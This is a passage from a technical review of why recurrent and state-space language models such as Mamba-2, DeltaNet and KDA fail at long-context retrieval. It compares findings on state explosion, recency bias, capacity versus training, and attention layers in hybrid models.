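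To measure how much early text affects a model's output, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared the model's next-token probabilities after a full text with its probabilities after only the later part. Their score is half the sum of the absolute differences, so a score of 0 means the early part makes no difference. If the full text gives two candidate tokens 70% and 30%, and the later part alone gives them 20% and 80%, the score is 0.5. In texts four times the training length, removing the earliest tokens changed the predictions of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 a great deal, even though tokens thousands of positions back should hardly matter in ordinary text.

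If unfamiliar states cause the failure, training on such states should fix it, even when the training texts are short. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by training the released models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with different starting states. The table shows whether each model could then predict text well beyond its training length.

| Starting state in the extra training | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
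|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of one fixed strength | Slightly better | No | No |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states, fitted for each head | Much better | Much better | No |
| Final state of an unrelated text (state passing) | Yes, to 32,000 tokens | Yes, to 32,000 tokens | Yes, to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | Yes, to 32,000 tokens | Yes, to 32,000 tokens | Yes, to 32,000 tokens |

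The method worked better when the starting states were closer to real ones. After 500 training steps with state passing, models trained on 2,000 tokens kept predicting well up to 128,000. State passing also worked for the original Mamba, GLA and RWKV-6. It made the state of the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 larger at almost every position, but the state no longer changed much as the text went on. A large state is therefore harmless if the model has learned to work with it.

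For the passkey experiment, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used fitted noise instead of state passing, because the final state of a passkey example comes right after the answer. They trained the models for 1,000 steps on passkey texts of 2,048 tokens. Models trained with noise in the starting state handled texts at least twice as long as models trained the same way without it, and the 780-million-parameter model found every passkey at 256,000 tokens. This is less surprising than Chen and colleagues' result at the same length, because a model trained on the task can learn to ignore the filler, so that the length of the text hardly matters.

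State passing helped less with copying. A small Mamba-2 trained to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of the characters right at 300 tokens without state passing, and 47% with it. Familiar starting states evidently don't solve the whole problem, and copying a string that long also requires the model to remember much more information than a passkey does.

### A bias toward recent tokens

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, describe almost the opposite fault. They define a token's influence as how much a small change to it would alter a later output, and they prove that within one layer this influence shrinks at least exponentially with distance. For a token at position s and an output at position t, it is at most proportional to

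exp(−κ(t − s))

where κ grows with ln(1/A_max) and A_max is the largest gate value in the text. The proof covers layers that multiply each entry of the state by its own number between 0 and 1, as Mamba, Mamba-2 and GLA do. The delta rule also mixes entries with one another, so models that use it fall outside this form.

The theorem doesn't establish how fast the influence fades in practice. The strength of the bias depends on the gate values a model has learned. A constant gate of 0.999 would erase almost everything over 8,000 tokens, but in the heads that Chen and colleagues examined, the exponential term would stay at 0.997, which is hardly any loss.

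Wang and colleagues therefore measured influence in Mamba models of several sizes. It fell exponentially with distance both before and after training, so the models didn't just learn this bias from the text. They also ran a needle test on Mamba-Codestral-7B, which can take up to 256,000 tokens, and on the Transformer Mistral-7B. The Mamba model found needles near the end of the text more often than needles near the start, while position made little difference to Mistral's results.

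An image classification test shows how strong the bias toward recent input can be. The models read each image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. Noise in the last 32 pixels lowered Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise in the first 32 lowered it only to 65.8%. A Transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the start. However, the small Mamba model learned only to classify images, and it may never have needed the first pixels.

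More layers can carry information further, since each layer passes on what the one below has gathered. But Wang and colleagues found that Mamba models trained on 2,048 tokens did worse with more than 48 layers than with 16. They blame over-smoothing. A recurrent state works much like a running average, and averages differ less from one another than the things averaged. They prove that, under certain conditions, the largest difference between two states in a text of T tokens is at most

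(1 − A_min^(T−1)) × the largest difference between two inputs

where A_min is the smallest gate value. With many layers, the vectors for different tokens become more and more alike. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, they did so faster than in a Transformer of the same size. The bound itself does little to explain this in long texts, because for any gate value clearly below 1 the factor is practically 1.

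The two faults require opposite changes to the gate values. Values near 1 preserve old tokens but average over more of the text, while values near 0 keep tokens distinct but lose older ones. Wang and colleagues therefore fixed one entry of each state's gate at 1 and another at 0, and let the model learn the rest. They tested this on associative recall with 256 key-value pairs. An ordinary Mamba scored 36.0% with two layers and 33.5% with four. Fixing one entry at 1 raised the two-layer score to 56.4%. Fixing both entries raised the four-layer score to 81.6%.

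This is good evidence that the ordinary models forgot too much for the task. But an entry that never decays adds up everything written to it, and Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to this accumulation. The recall tests vary the number of pairs, so their scores don't show whether such an entry causes trouble in very long texts.

### Where the accounts conflict and where they fit together

Chen and colleagues find that old tokens stay in the state too strongly, while Wang and colleagues find that they fade too fast. Both can be true of one model, because its heads forget at different rates. Lu and colleagues found decay factors close to 1 and close to 0 throughout the layers of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2. They show that a state tends to explode as its decay factor approaches 1 and to vanish as the factor approaches 0. In their measurements on mathematical text, the largest state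 norm rose from 131 to 1,331 between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the smallest fell from 0.0046 to 0.0007.

A token can strongly affect a model's output long after the model has lost the ability to retrieve it. In Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's test, the earliest tokens changed the predictions by leaving a state that the model couldn't use properly.

Training length may determine which fault dominates. A model trained on short texts learns to keep everything, so on longer texts its state grows beyond the range seen in training. With longer training texts, the model learns to forget, and may then lose early needles while still finding recent ones. Mamba-Codestral's results look like the second case. However, nobody has followed one model from the first fault to the second. The 370-million-parameter model that found passkeys at 256,000 tokens also shows that a model can learn to forget without losing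 everything old.

The explanations of Chen and colleagues and of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu are close, since a state that never stops growing is also one the model hasn't encountered in training. State passing can't easily distinguish between them, because it exposes the model to unfamiliar states and also trains it to forget. The inherited state comes from an unrelated text, so it doesn't help predict the new one. But starting from the preceding part of the same text, where the old content can help, worked about as well. This favors the idea that familiarity with such states matters most.

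The two papers disagree more clearly on whether a model needs long training texts. Chen and colleagues' law implies that the 370-million-parameter model needs training texts of about 61,000 tokens, yet Buitrago Ruiz and Gu extended a model of that size to 32,000 tokens by training it on 2,048-token sequences. The disagreement is odd because Chen and colleagues also carried the final state from one training sequence to the next, in runs of 12. If exposure to such states during training were enough to prevent collapse, their models should have stopped collapsing at much shorter training lengths. Their harsher test, which used a million line breaks instead of ordinary text, may explain the difference. Until someone runs both methods on the same test, the linear law is best treated as describing one training recipe.

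A model can also retain too little because training didn't teach it to store information. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) examines how training uses errors late in a text to correct how the model processes earlier parts. In MQAR, only a later question reveals whether the model stored a key-value pair properly. When Jiang blocked all corrections from crossing boundaries placed every 128 tokens, accuracy stayed at 0.6%, compared with 96.3% under ordinary training.

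Jiang then strengthened the corrections wherever they faded on the way back. In the test, a small Gated DeltaNet trained on texts of about 1,000 tokens had to remember 128 pairs through a longer and longer series of questions. With the stronger corrections, its accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 25.6% to 41.7%. The number of pairs stayed the same, so a growing list of facts can't explain the low accuracy at that length. But each further question also changes the state, and the setting was chosen using scores at the same lengths. The result therefore suggests that training affects retention, but is less reliable as a measure of how much.

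### How to tell too much retention from too little

The position of the needle and the length of the text before it have to vary separately. In an ordinary passkey test, a late needle always comes after a lot of text, and an early one always comes before a lot of text. The useful comparison is between the same late needle with and without the earlier text. The two faults predict different results:

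| Test | If the model keeps too much | If the model keeps too little |
|---|---|---|
| Late needle after a very long text | Fails | Succeeds |
| The same needle with the earlier text deleted | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Early needle followed by filler, total within the training length | Succeeds | Fails if the filler is long enough |
| Late needle after a very long text, with faster forgetting imposed | Improves | No improvement |
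| Early needle, with slower forgetting imposed | No improvement, or worse | Improves |

In tests so far, the released Mamba-2 models match the middle column, since they retrieve late needles in short texts but not in long ones. Mamba-Codestral is closer to the right-hand column. The decisive experiment would apply both faster and slower forgetting to the same pretrained model and test its retrieval of early and late needles in each case. Chen and colleagues imposed faster forgetting on pretrained models but measured perplexity. Wang and colleagues slowed forgetting, but in small models that they trained from scratch.

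Lim and Yoon (2026), in *Naju*, tested separately how well models keep information and how well they replace it. In the first test, the model had to recall key-value pairs scattered through a text. In the second, it had to track changing values by overwriting old ones. Both tests used texts of 2,048 tokens, four times the training length. GLA scored 0.07 on keeping and 0.88 on replacing, which means it retained too little. The recurrent model xLSTM scored 1.00 and 0.73, so its errors came from failing to replace old values. Mamba scored 0.62 and 0.77, and was weak at both.

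Lim and Yoon attribute Mamba's failure to overwrite to its step size, which controls both writing and forgetting. Their own model, Naju, controls the two separately and scored 0.99 and 0.89. However, the models were small, the tasks were artificial, and a failure to overwrite is different from an exploding state, so the scores don't apply directly to Mamba-2's failure on passkeys.

Such an experiment also has to hold the number of facts constant, because too many facts can cause errors at any length. In *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-Inst-7B between 15 and 160 key-value pairs and padded every text to 1,200 tokens, far below the model's training length of 8,000. The model returned slightly more than 80% of the values when there were few pairs, and its accuracy dropped steadily as they added more.

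## Is the state full, or does training fail to teach retrieval?

When a recurrent model loses a fact within its training length, its state may have run out of room, or the model may never have learned to store the fact and look it up. Only a larger state will fix the first problem, but different training might be enough to fix the second. Jelassi and colleagues raised the second possibility in 2024 because Mamba was slow to learn to copy strings even when its state was large enough to hold them.

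In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto tested both explanations on the same models. They trained four linear-attention models (DeltaNet, GLA, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA) and a softmax Transformer. Each had about 340 million parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu in sequences of 4,096 tokens. All five share the same 20-layer design except for the attention or recurrent part, so differences in their scores should come mostly from that part.

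### Where ordinary text reveals the gap

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) measures recall in natural text using pairs of adjacent tokens that have already occurred in the same text but are rare in the training data, with at most 1,250 occurrences. If a text mentions "Captain Varga" and later repeats "Captain", a model can predict "Varga" by recalling the earlier mention, but probably not from what it memorized in training. The second token of such a repeated pair is an associative recall (AR) hit.

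AR hits made up 6.4% of the tokens in the Pile but accounted for, on average, 82% of the perplexity gap between Transformers and gated-convolution models, among which Arora and colleagues counted RWKV. At about 360 million parameters, RWKV had a perplexity of 3.82 on AR hits, compared with 1.98 for the Transformer. On all other tokens, RWKV was slightly better, at 10.51 against 10.62. The finding was surprising because gated-convolution models had already solved the synthetic recall tests of the time. Each test had only one query, at a fixed position, and used a very small vocabulary, so the researchers designed MQAR as a harder replacement.

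Lindqvist and Orvieto applied the same measure to 16 million tokens of FineWeb-Edu that their models hadn't seen, and only 1.7% were AR hits. The share rose to 4.3% when they used *Zoology*'s tokenizer on a reduced version of the Pile, so the choice of text and tokenizer explains much of the difference between the two studies.

They also looked at rare tokens on their second appearance in a text, where the preceding token was either the same as the first time ("Captain Varga" again) or new ("Mrs. Varga"). The table gives the softmax model's loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token) and each linear-attention model's loss minus the softmax model's. A negative difference means the linear-attention model did better.

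| Token to predict | Softmax loss | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens except AR hits | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| AR hit, under 512 tokens back | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| AR hit, 512 or more back | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Rare token after a new token, 512 or more back | 5.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
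| Rare token after the same token, 512 or more back | 2.41 | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

The gap is widest when a rare token reappears at least 512 tokens later, following the same token as before. An extra loss of 0.52 to 0.85 means the linear-attention models typically gave the right token 43% to 59% of the probability that the softmax model gave it.

Training offers little reward for closing this gap. Over all AR hits, the linear-attention models' extra loss was 0.12 to 0.22. Because AR hits are rare, eliminating it would lower a model's average loss by only 0.002 to 0.004, out of about 2.4. But the softmax model learned to recall from the same text with the same weak reward, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

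The wording of a prompt also affects how much a model retrieves. On four question-answering benchmarks, KDA averaged 30% and softmax 29%. When Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced each question with the four words that come just before the answer in the document, KDA rose to 53% and softmax to 69%. To check that the models were using the document, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in it with unrelated words. On TriviaQA, KDA returned the replacement in 14.4% of cases after the original question and in 60.3% after the four-word cue. The prompt comes after the document, so the state at the end of the document is the same in both cases. In many of the failures, KDA's state therefore still contained the answer, but the model didn't retrieve it when given the question.

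### How many facts one layer can hold

To measure capacity, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small one-layer models on MQAR alone, with 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values. A state of 1,024 numbers was enough for about 32 pairs. States a quarter and four times that size followed the same rule, roughly one pair per 32 numbers. Changing the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference if the state stayed the same size. (The counting bound would allow about 40 times as many pairs at 16 bits per number.)

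Recall therefore depends on state size, but the limit is far above what a passkey requires. Each layer of the 340-million-parameter models has a state of 131,072 numbers. With a vocabulary about as large as the models', storing each pair took 36 numbers, so one layer should hold about 3,600 pairs. The researchers tested this by training single layers of that size on 16,000-token texts containing 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them, and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

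Copying random tokens gave a similar rate in small models, about one token per 30 numbers in the state. The designs differed more in full-size layers. With 4,096 tokens to copy, plain linear attention got 91% right and DeltaNet 90%, while GLA got 67% and KDA 49%, although all four had states of the same size. GLA and KDA have a separate forget gate for each row of the state, and training left many of these gates erasing content even though the copying task rewarded keeping all of it. In KDA, 44% of the rows lost half their content in less than one token, as did 31% in GLA.

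### Language models that could copy but didn't

Lindqvist and Orvieto next gave two of the trained language models the same passage twice in a row and scored their predictions on the second copy. They used teacher forcing, in which the model always sees the correct earlier tokens of the copy. This lets it guess about half the tokens from the wording alone, even if it has never seen the passage.

With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the copy correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was close to the 50% it reached without the passage, so having read it once hardly helped. (Softmax fell to 33% at that length, because the two copies together were longer than its training texts.)

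The researchers then trained DeltaNet to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8%. After further training on longer passages, it reached 98% at 16,384 tokens. The size of the state hadn't changed, so lack of room can't explain why the ordinary model failed at 4,096 tokens.

This training lowered the model's prediction accuracy from 49.4% to 22.4% on text it hadn't just read. The experiment shows that the state is large enough for copying, but not whether one model can both copy well and predict new text well.

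### When poor training looks like a full state

Some earlier evidence for a capacity limit came from models that may just have been hard to train. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) did more than 3,000 training runs, mostly to see how results depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Transformers learned MQAR at a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly at a few, which the coarser search in *Zoology* could have missed. With a finer search, Mamba solved MQAR on texts much longer than the width of its hidden vectors, although earlier work had argued that the width must roughly equal the length. Wider models still did better, as one would expect if the size of the state also limits recall.

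The starting weights matter too. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) set Mamba-2's forget gate close to 1 before training and made its queries resemble its keys, so that each layer began as something close to linear attention. On a copying task, a model that started this way with keys of 32 numbers did about as well as one with the usual starting weights and keys of 512 numbers. With the usual weights, enlarging the state hardly increased the length of string the model could copy, so an experiment using only those weights could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about capacity.

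The design of state-space models probably makes retrieval harder to learn. According to *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), these models develop the same two-step retrieval mechanism as Transformers, but with smoother and less distinct patterns.

### Two changes to language-model training

Lindqvist and Orvieto then tried to teach retrieval without giving up ordinary language modeling. They made two changes during the last 20% of training and kept the architecture and the number of tokens and training steps the same.

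The first change, sentence repetition, copies passages averaging 64 tokens to a later point in the same training text. When copied text made up about 10% of the tokens, the share of AR hits rose from 1.7% to 2.86%.

The other change gives extra weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a long context. For each token, the researchers compared p_full, the probability the model gave it after reading the whole preceding text, with p_short, the probability it gave after reading at most the last 512 tokens:

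weight = the smaller of p_full / p_short and 5, if p_full / p_short is above 2.72

weight = 1 otherwise

If the long context raises a token's probability from 15% to 60%, the ratio is 4 and the token counts four times as much in training. If the probability rises from 30% to 60%, the ratio is 2 and the weight stays at 1. Tokens with fewer than 128 tokens of short context also keep a weight of 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the average at 1. One weakness of the method is that a token gets no extra weight if the model doesn't yet use the distant cue that would help predict it.

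The table shows average scores, in percent, on two document-extraction benchmarks and on the four question-answering benchmarks. In document extraction, the model has to pull details such as a film's director out of a document. The table also gives average perplexity (lower is better) on two sets of ordinary text.

| Model | Training | Document extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
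| Average of four linear-attention models | Ordinary | 15.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| | Sentence repetition | 26.6 | 28.6 | 30.7 |
| | Extra weights | 23.6 | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| | Both | 34.2 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| KDA | Ordinary | 21.0 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| | Both | 39.1 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| | Both, throughout training | 48.9 | 36.2 | 29.6 |
| Softmax | Ordinary | 52.1 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| | Both | 65.4 | 36.1 | 32.8 |

Repetition mainly helped with document extraction, and the extra weights helped more with question answering. Together they more than doubled the linear-attention models' extraction score but raised perplexity by about 2 points. Using both changes from the start of training raised KDA's extraction score by another 10 points without raising perplexity further.

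With both changes, all four linear-attention models also had a lower loss on distant AR hits than the softmax model did with ordinary training. But the softmax model improved too when it was trained the same way. With ordinary training, the linear-attention models' loss was 0.33 to 0.56 higher than the softmax model's. When every model was trained with both changes, it was still 0.22 to 0.34 higher, so the gap shrank by only about a third.

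### Needles that the state had kept

Lindqvist and Orvieto tested KDA on RULER's three single-needle tasks and on a fourth with a two-word answer. They used the standard prompt, the same prompt with a colon at the end, and a prompt that repeats the needle's wording up to the answer. The table gives average scores in percent over texts of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The teacher-forcing column shows the share of individual answer tokens that KDA predicted correctly with the colon prompt, excluding the two-word task.

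| KDA's training | Standard prompt | Colon added | Needle's wording repeated | Teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.2 | 45.9 | 53.1 | 91.9 |
| Both changes, last 20% of training | 39.3 | 51.7 | 66.8 | 95.9 |
| Both changes, throughout training | 54.4 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 98.1 |

The ordinary KDA model found 99% of the numbers hidden in 4,000 tokens of repeated filler. With essays as the haystack, it found 55% at that length, and 97% when the prompt repeated the needle's wording. The state after the essays was the same with either prompt, so it still held most of the numbers the model had missed. At 8,000 tokens, twice the training length, repeating the wording raised the score only from 11% to 32%.

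Teacher forcing makes recall look better than it is. On the three tasks tested with teacher forcing, KDA gave a complete correct answer about 60% of the time when given the same prompt. Much of the difference comes from small errors adding up over a long answer. At 2,000 tokens, KDA predicted 97% of UUID tokens correctly but returned only 38% of whole UUIDs correctly. If a UUID takes about 32 tokens and the errors are independent, the expected share is 0.97^32, or 38%. At 4,000 tokens, KDA's per-token accuracy was 91%, so the expected share is 5%, which matches its score.

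Training with the extra weights also fixed a failure at 2,000 tokens that seemed to come from the update rule. On repeated filler, where GLA does badly, it found 10% of the numbers at that length after ordinary training and 99% with the extra weights. At 8,000 tokens, it still found only 2%.

The gains were uneven. After training with both changes throughout, KDA found 99% of numbers in essays at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. At 4,000 tokens it found 99% when the prompt repeated the needle's wording, so its state still held the numbers. With the standard prompt at 4,000 tokens, training with sentence repetition alone lowered Gated DeltaNet's score on the same task from 48% to 21%.

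Neither change helped with RULER's two hardest needle tasks, in which the haystack consists entirely of other needles. Every recurrent model scored about zero on both tasks at every length, while softmax scored up to 99% on the easier one. The recurrent models failed even on the 2,000-token texts, which contain far fewer pairs than a single layer can learn to hold on MQAR.

### Birdie: practice at copying during pretraining

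*Birdie* (Blouir, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that next-token prediction barely requires retrieval, because nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one and developers often remove repeated text from the training data. It therefore mixed ordinary prediction with tasks such as copying a passage, restoring shuffled text and finding the words between two given markers. A small model adjusted the mixture during training. The language models could also read the prompt in both directions before answering.

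The Birdie paper tested this on Hawk, a recurrent model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 32 billion training tokens. Every model was briefly trained on phonebooks, then asked for numbers from lists of 750 to 800 entries. The ordinary Hawk did poorly even when asked for one number. The Hawk trained with Birdie returned a single number correctly from all 1,024 test phonebooks, though its accuracy fell as it was asked for more numbers at once, up to 32.

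On SQuAD, Hawk's score rose from 16.6% to 55.8%. Only part of that gain came from the new training tasks, because a version that read the prompt in only one direction scored 27.2%. The Transformer also improved, from 63.6% to 76.1%. Blouir and colleagues tried adding the new tasks after ordinary pretraining, but that didn't work. Lindqvist and Orvieto succeeded with changes made late in training, but they kept next-token prediction as the main objective.

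### Just Read Twice: choosing what to store

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina et al., 2024) studied how the order of a text affects recall, using two lists of tokens that shared an element. The model had to remember the first list while reading the second, and it did better when the shorter list came first. The order mattered most for models with small states.

The paper's simplest remedy was to repeat the whole prompt, so that the model had already processed the question when it reached the second copy of the document. This raised the average score across six benchmarks by 11.0 points without any extra training. The paper describes this as an average over 16 recurrent models, but two of the 16 in its table are Transformers. The 14 recurrent models gained 11.3 points on average and the Transformers gained 9.3. Much of the benefit therefore has little to do with a fixed state.

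Arora and colleagues also built a recurrent model that reads the first 1,024 tokens of a prompt in both directions. At 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 49.5%, compared with 42.6% for a similar one-way model and 51.4% for a Transformer. It fell further behind the Transformer on longer documents, scoring 55.2% compared with 79.7% on one of the extraction benchmarks at 2,000 tokens.

These results don't settle whether the state is full. Knowing the question first helps both a model with limited room and a model that is bad at choosing what to store. The researchers also prove that, even with a second reading, the state needs a number of bits proportional to the length of the shorter list to compare two lists.

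### How far the training explanation goes

For short texts, there is strong evidence that the state is not full. After copy training, DeltaNet reproduced 4,096 tokens almost perfectly without a larger state, and with a better-worded prompt, KDA retrieved needles it had seemed to lose. Both comparisons are within a single design, so differences between designs can't explain the results.

It is less clear how much training can help larger models, because Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models were small and the best training recipe might change with scale. They also trained only one model per setting, so minor differences between settings may be due to chance. Under the same training, Transformers with softmax attention still did better than recurrent models on distant AR hits.

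State size still matters once a text contains enough to remember. Shen and colleagues gave GLA and Mamba-2 the same additional training with and without a fourfold larger state in some layers, and the models with the larger state had better recall. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) argues that only a larger state can raise the capacity limit. Lindqvist and Orvieto's measurements also imply a finite limit. At 36 numbers per pair, all 20 layers of one of their models could hold about 73,000 pairs if the layers' capacities added up. A phonebook with a few hundred thousand entries would therefore be too large for that model, however good its training.

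## Does retrieval return when a model can look back at earlier tokens?

A KV cache can hold a phonebook too large for a recurrent state. Adding a few attention layers to a fixed-state model restores most of its missing retrieval ability, and a few attention heads can be enough. Because the cache grows with the text, researchers have also tried keeping only part of it or searching it without reading every entry.

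### A controlled comparison at 8 billion parameters

The best comparison of designs is in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024). It compares a Transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with a little over 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, with a training length of 4,096. The hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Attention makes up 7% of all its layers, or 14% of the layers that move information between tokens. Because the hybrid has so few attention layers, and their heads share keys and values, it caches 8,192 numbers per token, compared with 262,144 for the Transformer.

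Waleffe and colleagues chose this share by training small hybrids with different numbers of attention layers. The hybrids predicted text best when about 8% of their layers were attention layers. The researchers didn't choose the share for its effect on retrieval.

In the phonebook test, Mamba-2 started giving wrong numbers once the list was longer than about 1,000 tokens. Models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens failed at about 500. The wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so the state still held an approximate version of the entry. Naming the person before the list helped, but accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens. The Transformer and the hybrid were nearly perfect up to that length, and the hybrid made no mistakes up to 5,500 tokens. Each length had only 20 trials, but such a long run of perfect scores is unlikely to be luck.

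Waleffe and colleagues then trained versions of the hybrid on longer sequences, using another 50 billion tokens for each. The versions for 16,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens all handled phonebooks longer than their new training length. The 128,000-token version was still perfect at more than 150,000 tokens. The extended Transformers began to make mistakes as the phonebook approached their training length.

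The next table gives the RULER scores in percent. The last column is the average over all eight needle tasks.

| Model | Tested length | Passkey | Number in essays | UUID in essays | Number among other needles | UUID among other needles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 4K | 100 | 98.0 | 83.0 | 13.8 | 5.5 | 53.1 |
| Transformer | 4K | 100 | 100 | 75.3 | 94.0 | 58.0 | 89.8 |
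| Hybrid | 4K | 100 | 100 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 96.5 |
| Transformer | 16K | 100 | 99.5 | 75.8 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 82.4 |
| Hybrid | 16K | 100 | 100 | 81.5 | 92.3 | 83.0 | 91.1 |
| Transformer | 32K | 100 | 99.0 | 76.5 | 57.8 | 41.3 | 75.0 |
| Hybrid | 32K | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 76.5 | 81.5 | 88.0 |

The passkey task did not distinguish the models, because every model found every passkey. When the haystack consisted of other needles, Mamba-2 returned 13.8% of the numbers at 4,000 tokens and the hybrid returned 95.5%. The two models had the same training data and nearly the same size, so the hybrid's four attention layers are the most likely cause of the difference.

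The hybrid also beat the Transformer, which has eight times as many attention layers, so a larger cache can't explain the result. One likely reason is that the Transformer marks each token's position by rotating its queries and keys, a scheme that needs adjusting for longer texts. The hybrid has no explicit position encoding, which Waleffe and colleagues credit for its success beyond the training length.

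The hybrid's advantage didn't hold on every test with real documents. On a version of HotpotQA padded with random Wikipedia paragraphs, the 16,000-token Transformer scored 48.6 and the hybrid 42.2. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents interfere with the Mamba-2 states. But on RULER's version, which takes its padding from HotpotQA, the hybrid scored 44.0 and the Transformer 37.3, and they have no firm explanation for the reversal.

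### Hybrids at 256,000 tokens

*Jamba-1.5* (2024), a report by AI21 Labs, describes two much larger hybrids, each with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. The larger model has 398 billion parameters, of which 94 billion are active for each token. The table compares average percentage scores over all 13 RULER tasks and the size of the KV cache at 256,000 tokens.

| Model | 4K | 32K | 128K | 256K | KV cache |
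|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.5-Large (hybrid) | 96.7 | 96.0 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 9 GB |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini (hybrid) | 95.7 | 93.8 | 89.8 | 86.1 | 4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Transformer) | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 | – | 80 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Transformer) | 95.5 | 87.4 | 77.0 | – | 32 GB |

Jamba-1.5-Large lost less than three points between 4,000 and 256,000 tokens, using a cache about a ninth the size of the larger Llama's. The scores show that a hybrid can retrieve well at this length, but not that hybrids retrieve better than Transformers. AI21 trained its models on many long documents in a separate phase and added long examples to the final training, so the Jamba and Llama models differ greatly in training as well as design.

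Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a more recent hybrid with 10 full attention layers, does about as well. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) measured it at 96.0% on RULER.

### Which layers find the needle?

In the workshop paper *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three hybrid models to find out which part retrieves. They tested RecurrentGemma with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Jamba-Mini-1.6. The models had to find Kamradt's sentence about San Francisco in 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. With no attention while they generated the answer, all three failed, and repeating the whole prompt didn't help.

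The paper reports a score of 0% without attention, while Michalak's *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, the bachelor's thesis behind the paper, reports about 3% for Jamba. The scoring gives partial credit for phrases such as "sunny day", so a model can score a few points without remembering anything. The two documents also differ on how many heads Jamba needs. The paper describes retrieval as near-perfect with about 15% of the heads in each attention layer, but the thesis reports a 16.4% drop in the needle score at that setting.

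Switching off attention could have broken the models as a whole, since their other layers were trained to use its output. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Jamba lost only 6.6 points without attention, so it could still process text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it lost about 42 points and scored close to chance.

A more selective test hid only the needle's tokens from attention while the smaller RecurrentGemma generated its answer. The model's score fell from 50.3% to 3.7%. When attention could access only the needle, the score rose to 85.7%. Evidently, the model retrieved the answer through attention, and the surrounding text had been interfering with retrieval.

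Michalak and Abreu's results support the claim that these three hybrids can't retrieve without attention, which is narrower than their conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. They never removed the recurrent layers, which may prepare the information that attention retrieves. The experiment also doesn't show that recurrent layers can't learn to retrieve, since Waleffe and colleagues' pure Mamba-2 model found every passkey at about the same length. In a hybrid, the attention layers may learn to retrieve during training, leaving little training pressure on the recurrent layers to learn it too.

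### Gather heads and aggregate heads

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* describes how two kinds of heads can split the work of retrieval. Suppose a prompt lists words with numbers, one pair per line, and then asks for the number next to "scallops". A gather head collects each word and its number into the last token of that line. An aggregate head in a later layer then compares the question with these tokens and copies the content of the best match. The Transformer Llama-3.1-8B answered 85.6% of such questions correctly when the list had 20 pairs. Removing one gather head lowered this to 76%, and removing one aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

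In the hybrid model Zamba2-7B, the aggregate heads are in the attention layers. Stopping nine attention heads from aggregating, while leaving all the Mamba-2 layers intact, lowered the model's MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9% (guessing gives 25%). Scores on other knowledge tests stayed at 70%. MMLU is partly a retrieval test because the model has to answer with the letter printed beside the right option.

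The opposite experiment gave a matching result. The researchers trained Mamba-2 layers one at a time to imitate the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then assembled them into a model. It scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for Llama. Putting back Llama's original 17th layer raised the score to 50%. Putting back just one head from that layer raised it from 33% to 44%. Most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

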